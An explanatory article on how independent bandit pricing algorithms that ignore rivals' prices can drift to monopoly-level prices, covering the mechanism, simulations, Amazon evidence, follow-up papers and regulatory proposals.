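In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Hansen and colleagues studied two competing sellers who each set prices with a bandit algorithm that ignores the other's price. The researchers found that prices end up near the competitive level when profits are very noisy, but near the monopoly level when profits are predictable.

Sellers have a practical reason to ignore their rivals' prices. An online shop with millions of products can learn how profit depends on its own price for a product much more easily than how it depends on every seller's price. A 2016 study of Amazon by Chen, Mislove and Wilson estimated that only 2.4% of sellers used algorithms that considered competitors' prices.

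### How the algorithm chooses a price

The algorithm, called upper confidence bound (UCB), divides time into short periods of, say, 15 minutes. In each period the seller charges one price from a fixed list and records the profit. Every price has a score,

average profit so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*),

where *t* is the number of the current period and *n* is how often the seller has charged that price. The algorithm picks the price with the highest score. In period 100, a price with 4 tries behind it gets a bonus of 1.52, and a price with 90 tries gets 0.32. A neglected price therefore gets another chance eventually, even if it did badly before.

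A monopolist who uses UCB is certain to find the best price in the long run, but a seller with a competitor is not, because the algorithm treats profit changes caused by the competitor as random noise. In the terms of Pai's earlier work, the algorithm's model is misspecified.

### Why buyers seem less sensitive to price

In the paper's main example, production costs nothing and each seller's sales are

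0.48 − 0.9 × own price + 0.6 × rival's price.

If the rival charges 0.40, a seller who charges *p* earns *p* × (0.72 − 0.9*p*), which is largest at *p* = 0.40. So 0.40 is the competitive price, and each seller earns 0.144. If the two sellers acted as one firm, both would charge 0.80 and each would earn 0.192.

Both sellers charging 0.80 is not a Nash equilibrium. If one charges 0.80, the other maximizes its profit by charging about 0.53, earning 0.256 instead of 0.192. But a seller can discover this only by charging less while the rival's price stays high.

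Suppose instead that the two prices always move together. Sales at a shared price *p* are then 0.48 − 0.3*p*. A seller that raises its price by 0.10 alone loses 0.09 in sales, but if both do, each loses only 0.03, because neither loses customers to the other. A seller who knows only its own prices and sales would conclude that buyers are a third as sensitive to its price as they really are. The price that maximises *p* × (0.48 − 0.3*p*) is 0.80, so each seller would choose the joint-monopoly price without meaning to. UCB doesn't estimate a demand curve, but its profit averages contain the same error.

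### How independent prices come to match

This leaves the question of why the prices of two independent algorithms should move together. Hansen and colleagues proved that they do when there are only two possible prices, profits have no random variation and both sellers use UCB. If the two prices are 0.40 and 0.80, the demand formula gives these profits:

| | Rival charges 0.40 | Rival charges 0.80 |
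|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 0.40 | 0.144 | 0.240 |
| Seller charges 0.80 | 0 | 0.192 |

Each seller earns more by charging the low price, whatever its rival does, but both earn more if they both charge the high price than if they both charge the low one. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

An untried price has an infinite score, so each seller spends the first two periods trying each price once. If they try them in the same order, both record a profit of 0.192 for the high price and 0.144 for the low one. If they try them in opposite orders, both record 0 for the high price and 0.24 for the low one. Either way, their records are identical after two periods, so they choose the same price in period 3 and earn the same profit. Their records therefore stay identical, and they choose the same price in every later period.

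From then on, neither seller sees what undercutting would earn. Each new try of the high price earns 0.192 and each new try of the low price 0.144, so the high price's average recovers even from a bad start. After seven tries of each, for example, the high price averages 0.165 and the low price 0.158. The sellers still try the low price occasionally, when its bonus has grown large enough, but the number of these tries grows only with the logarithm of time. The low price's share of all periods therefore tends to zero, though this can be slow. With these profits, the sellers would charge the low price in about a fifth of the first 10,000 periods and about 0.5% of the first 2 million.

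Random variation in profits can break the pattern. The sellers' records then differ, so they try prices at different times and each sometimes records the gain from undercutting the other. With enough variation, both learn to charge 0.40. They then rarely try 0.80 in the same period, so their average profit from charging 0.80 falls towards 0.

### Simulations and Amazon prices

To see how much noise this takes, Hansen and colleagues simulated sellers choosing among 91 prices from 0.10 to 1.00. They ran each market for 2 million periods, 500 times at each noise level, and looked at the last 1,000 periods. The signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the effect of a price change on profit with random variation, ranged from 1/10 to 10.

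| Signal-to-noise ratio | Largest random change in profit | Median price | Runs with the two prices less than 0.01 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 10 | 0.47 | 3% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 25% |
| 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 54% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 69% |

High prices can arise with noise, although the theorem assumes none. Even at the highest ratio, the random changes of up to 0.1 are about twice the difference between the profits of 0.192 and 0.144. Because of their mistake, the sellers at that ratio earned only 81% of what they could have earned by responding as well as possible to each other's prices.

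Two further simulations support the explanation that matching prices cause the high prices. In one, both sellers used an ε-greedy algorithm, which charged a random price 1% of the time and otherwise the price with the best average profit. The random prices kept the sellers' prices from matching, and the median price was about 0.41 at almost every noise level. In the other, one seller used UCB and the second copied its price immediately. The median price was at least 0.65 with the most noise and reached 0.80 with the least.

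Hansen and his co-authors also looked for the pattern in the prices that Chen, Mislove and Wilson had collected from Amazon in 2014 and 2015. They compared the top two sellers' prices for each of 830 products and found that the two were almost unrelated for many products and moved nearly in step for many others. The data did not include sales, so the researchers used the number of new reviews per day as a stand-in. Where reviews arrived most steadily, the top two sellers' prices tended to move together more and to be higher relative to other sellers' prices. The difference in price levels was the clearer of the two.

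This is weak evidence for the mechanism, and Hansen and colleagues did not claim that it caused these patterns. They did not know the sellers' algorithms, demand or costs, and the products were not randomly selected. Two sellers who buy from the same wholesaler, for example, might change their prices together because their costs change together. The researchers did find evidence against one other explanation, that the sellers were tracking each other's prices. Prices moved together less closely when Chen and co-authors had identified one or both sellers as using algorithms that tracked other sellers' prices.

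### Different algorithms, timing and noise

The theorem assumes identical algorithms that start at the same time. In *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024), Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan extended it to any pair of identical bandit algorithms that make no random choices, then simulated markets where the sellers differed. When two UCB sellers used exploration bonuses of different sizes, 41.3% of 73,000 simulated markets still ended with both sellers favouring the high price. When one seller started up to 99 periods before the other, 37.7% of 71,000 markets did. In these simulations, where profits had no random variation, differences between sellers made high prices less certain but did not prevent them.

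Random choices by the algorithms themselves are a better safeguard. Douglas and colleagues proved that two ε-greedy sellers who never reduce their random experiments always learn to compete in the long run. But sellers lose money when they try bad prices, so many would experiment less over time, and then either outcome is possible. As a rule of thumb, reducing the experiments slowly tends to lead to high prices if sellers earn more than four times as much when both charge the high price as when both charge the low one. In the example with 0.40 and 0.80, they earn only a third more, so they would probably end up competing.

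Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found high prices even when the rate of random experiments never falls. Their sellers go through cycles. While both charge the high price, occasional experiments show that undercutting is more profitable, and both soon switch to the low price. Their estimate of the low price's profit then falls quickly. They seldom charge the high price during this time, so their estimate of its profit stays high and they return to it. These algorithms give recent profits more weight, while those of Douglas and colleagues weight the whole past equally, which probably explains the different results. The cycles disappear if an algorithm updates its estimates for all prices at the same speed.

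Two papers from 2026 study sellers who fit a straight line to their own past prices and sales, then charge whatever price the line implies is best. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, argue that many firms' pricing is closer to this than to more complex learning algorithms. Their sellers first set prices independently at random, then stop experimenting. Prices end up too high if the sellers' starting prices were similar and either all above or all below the competitive price. For example, if all start too low, they all raise their prices at about the same time, which makes buyers seem less sensitive to price. With two sellers, at least a quarter of the possible combinations of average starting prices lead to prices that are too high. Baek and colleagues got similar results in simulations based on the rental market in Greater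 Boston.

Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, reached a more reassuring conclusion because the sellers in their model can keep experimenting. If all sellers experiment independently at a constant rate, prices converge to the competitive level despite noisy demand. If the experiments fade, prices can settle anywhere from near the competitive level to near the monopoly level, depending on chance. The two papers are compatible because independent experiments protect buyers only while sellers continue them.

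Staggered timing does not reliably protect against high prices either. According to Baek and colleagues, Lin and Sarıtaç showed in 2025 that prices can become too high because sellers' algorithms respond at different speeds. It is also unclear whether more sellers would help. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that collusion is harder to sustain with more firms, both in theory and in laboratory experiments. But in the model of Baek and her co-authors, starting prices are more likely to lead to high final prices when there are more sellers, at least if all the sellers draw their starting prices from the same range.

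### Whether this is collusion

In the best-known study of pricing algorithms, Emilio Calvano and three co-authors simulated sellers whose algorithms could see each other's past prices. *Collusive Outcomes via Pricing Algorithms* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2021), a survey for policymakers, describes how these algorithms learned to respond to a price cut with a price war and then gradually return to high prices. Nobody had programmed them to do this. The threat of a price war keeps high prices stable because a seller that undercuts the others gains at first but loses later.

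The UCB sellers make no such threats. A seller who cut its price from 0.80 to 0.53 would immediately earn 0.064 more per period, and it keeps its price high only because its records don't show this gain. Calvano and co-authors use the word "collusion" only when rewards and punishments keep prices high, and not when high prices result from a "failure to optimize". By this definition, the sellers in the 2021 paper are making a shared mistake rather than colluding. Wu and Zeevi similarly call high prices among sellers who ignore their rivals "failures to learn".

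Buyers pay the same price whatever the name, but the distinction affects how long high prices are likely to last, because a seller who discovers the mistake has a reason to correct it. Wu and Zeevi concluded that sellers who take rivals' prices into account earn more than those who don't, so they expect all sellers to start doing this and prices to become competitive. But their comparison assumes that sellers who ignore rivals keep paying for constant experiments. Hansen and colleagues had pointed out that sellers may jointly gain from being "willfully misspecified". In their example, each seller earns 0.192 at the monopoly price and 0.144 at the competitive one, so a group of sellers might prefer to keep ignoring each other's prices.

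Evidence from real markets does not settle whether learned threats or matching mistakes matter more. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Either mechanism could produce this result.

### What regulators could do

Pai and his co-authors concluded in their survey that preventing algorithms from seeing competitors' prices may not be enough to keep prices competitive. They also advised regulators to pay particular attention to markets with stable demand, where profits depend fairly predictably on price and sellers' experiments are more likely to become synchronized. They warned, too, about markets in which a few companies supply pricing software to many competitors. They based this warning on a model by Joseph Harrington in which a supplier designs its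 software to raise its customers' joint profits.

In *When AI is used to set prices* (2021), a press release about the 2021 paper, Pai said, "The challenge for regulators in the future will be to strike a balance." He said existing concerns focused on algorithms that track competitors' prices and implicitly threaten retaliation, but that algorithms that ignore those prices can have similar effects.

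Pai returned to the subject in October 2025, commenting on a paper by Arunachaleswaran, Collina, Aaron Roth (his co-author on privacy) and two other computer scientists. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* shows that high prices can arise without threats even when neither seller is making a mistake. One seller uses a learning algorithm with no swap regret, meaning that in the long run it could not have earned more by replacing every use of one price with another. The other seller ignores the competition and draws each price at random from a fixed distribution that strongly favours high prices. The learning algorithm responds by charging high prices too, and the other seller profits by occasionally undercutting it. Both earn a substantial share of what a monopolist would, and neither could gain by switching to a different algorithm.

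In Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, Pai said that "without some notion of a threat or an agreement", a regulator would find it very hard to object to the prices, and that this was one reason he considered the paper important. The same difficulty applies to the UCB sellers in his own paper. He added, "We still don't understand nearly as much as we want."

Jason Hartline, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, was more confident of a solution. He proposed banning all pricing algorithms except those with no swap regret, because prices become competitive if every seller uses one. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), he and two graduate students had devised a way to check for this property without seeing an algorithm's code. A weaker test would compare a seller's profit only with what the best single price would have earned. *Regulation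 of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) explains that this would not be enough, because one seller could manipulate another into charging high prices and both could still pass.

The UCB sellers would fail Hartline's test because, when both charge 0.80, each could earn 0.064 more per period by charging 0.53 instead. The seller with the fixed distribution in Roth's example would also fail. Hartline does not consider that example collusion, because "Collusion is a two-way thing" and a single seller must be able to avoid colluding. He acknowledged that his rule would not prevent every bad outcome when algorithms compete with people. Roth doubted that regulators could easily decide what to ban, since a seller can have regret just by being "kind of dumb", which has not historically been illegal.
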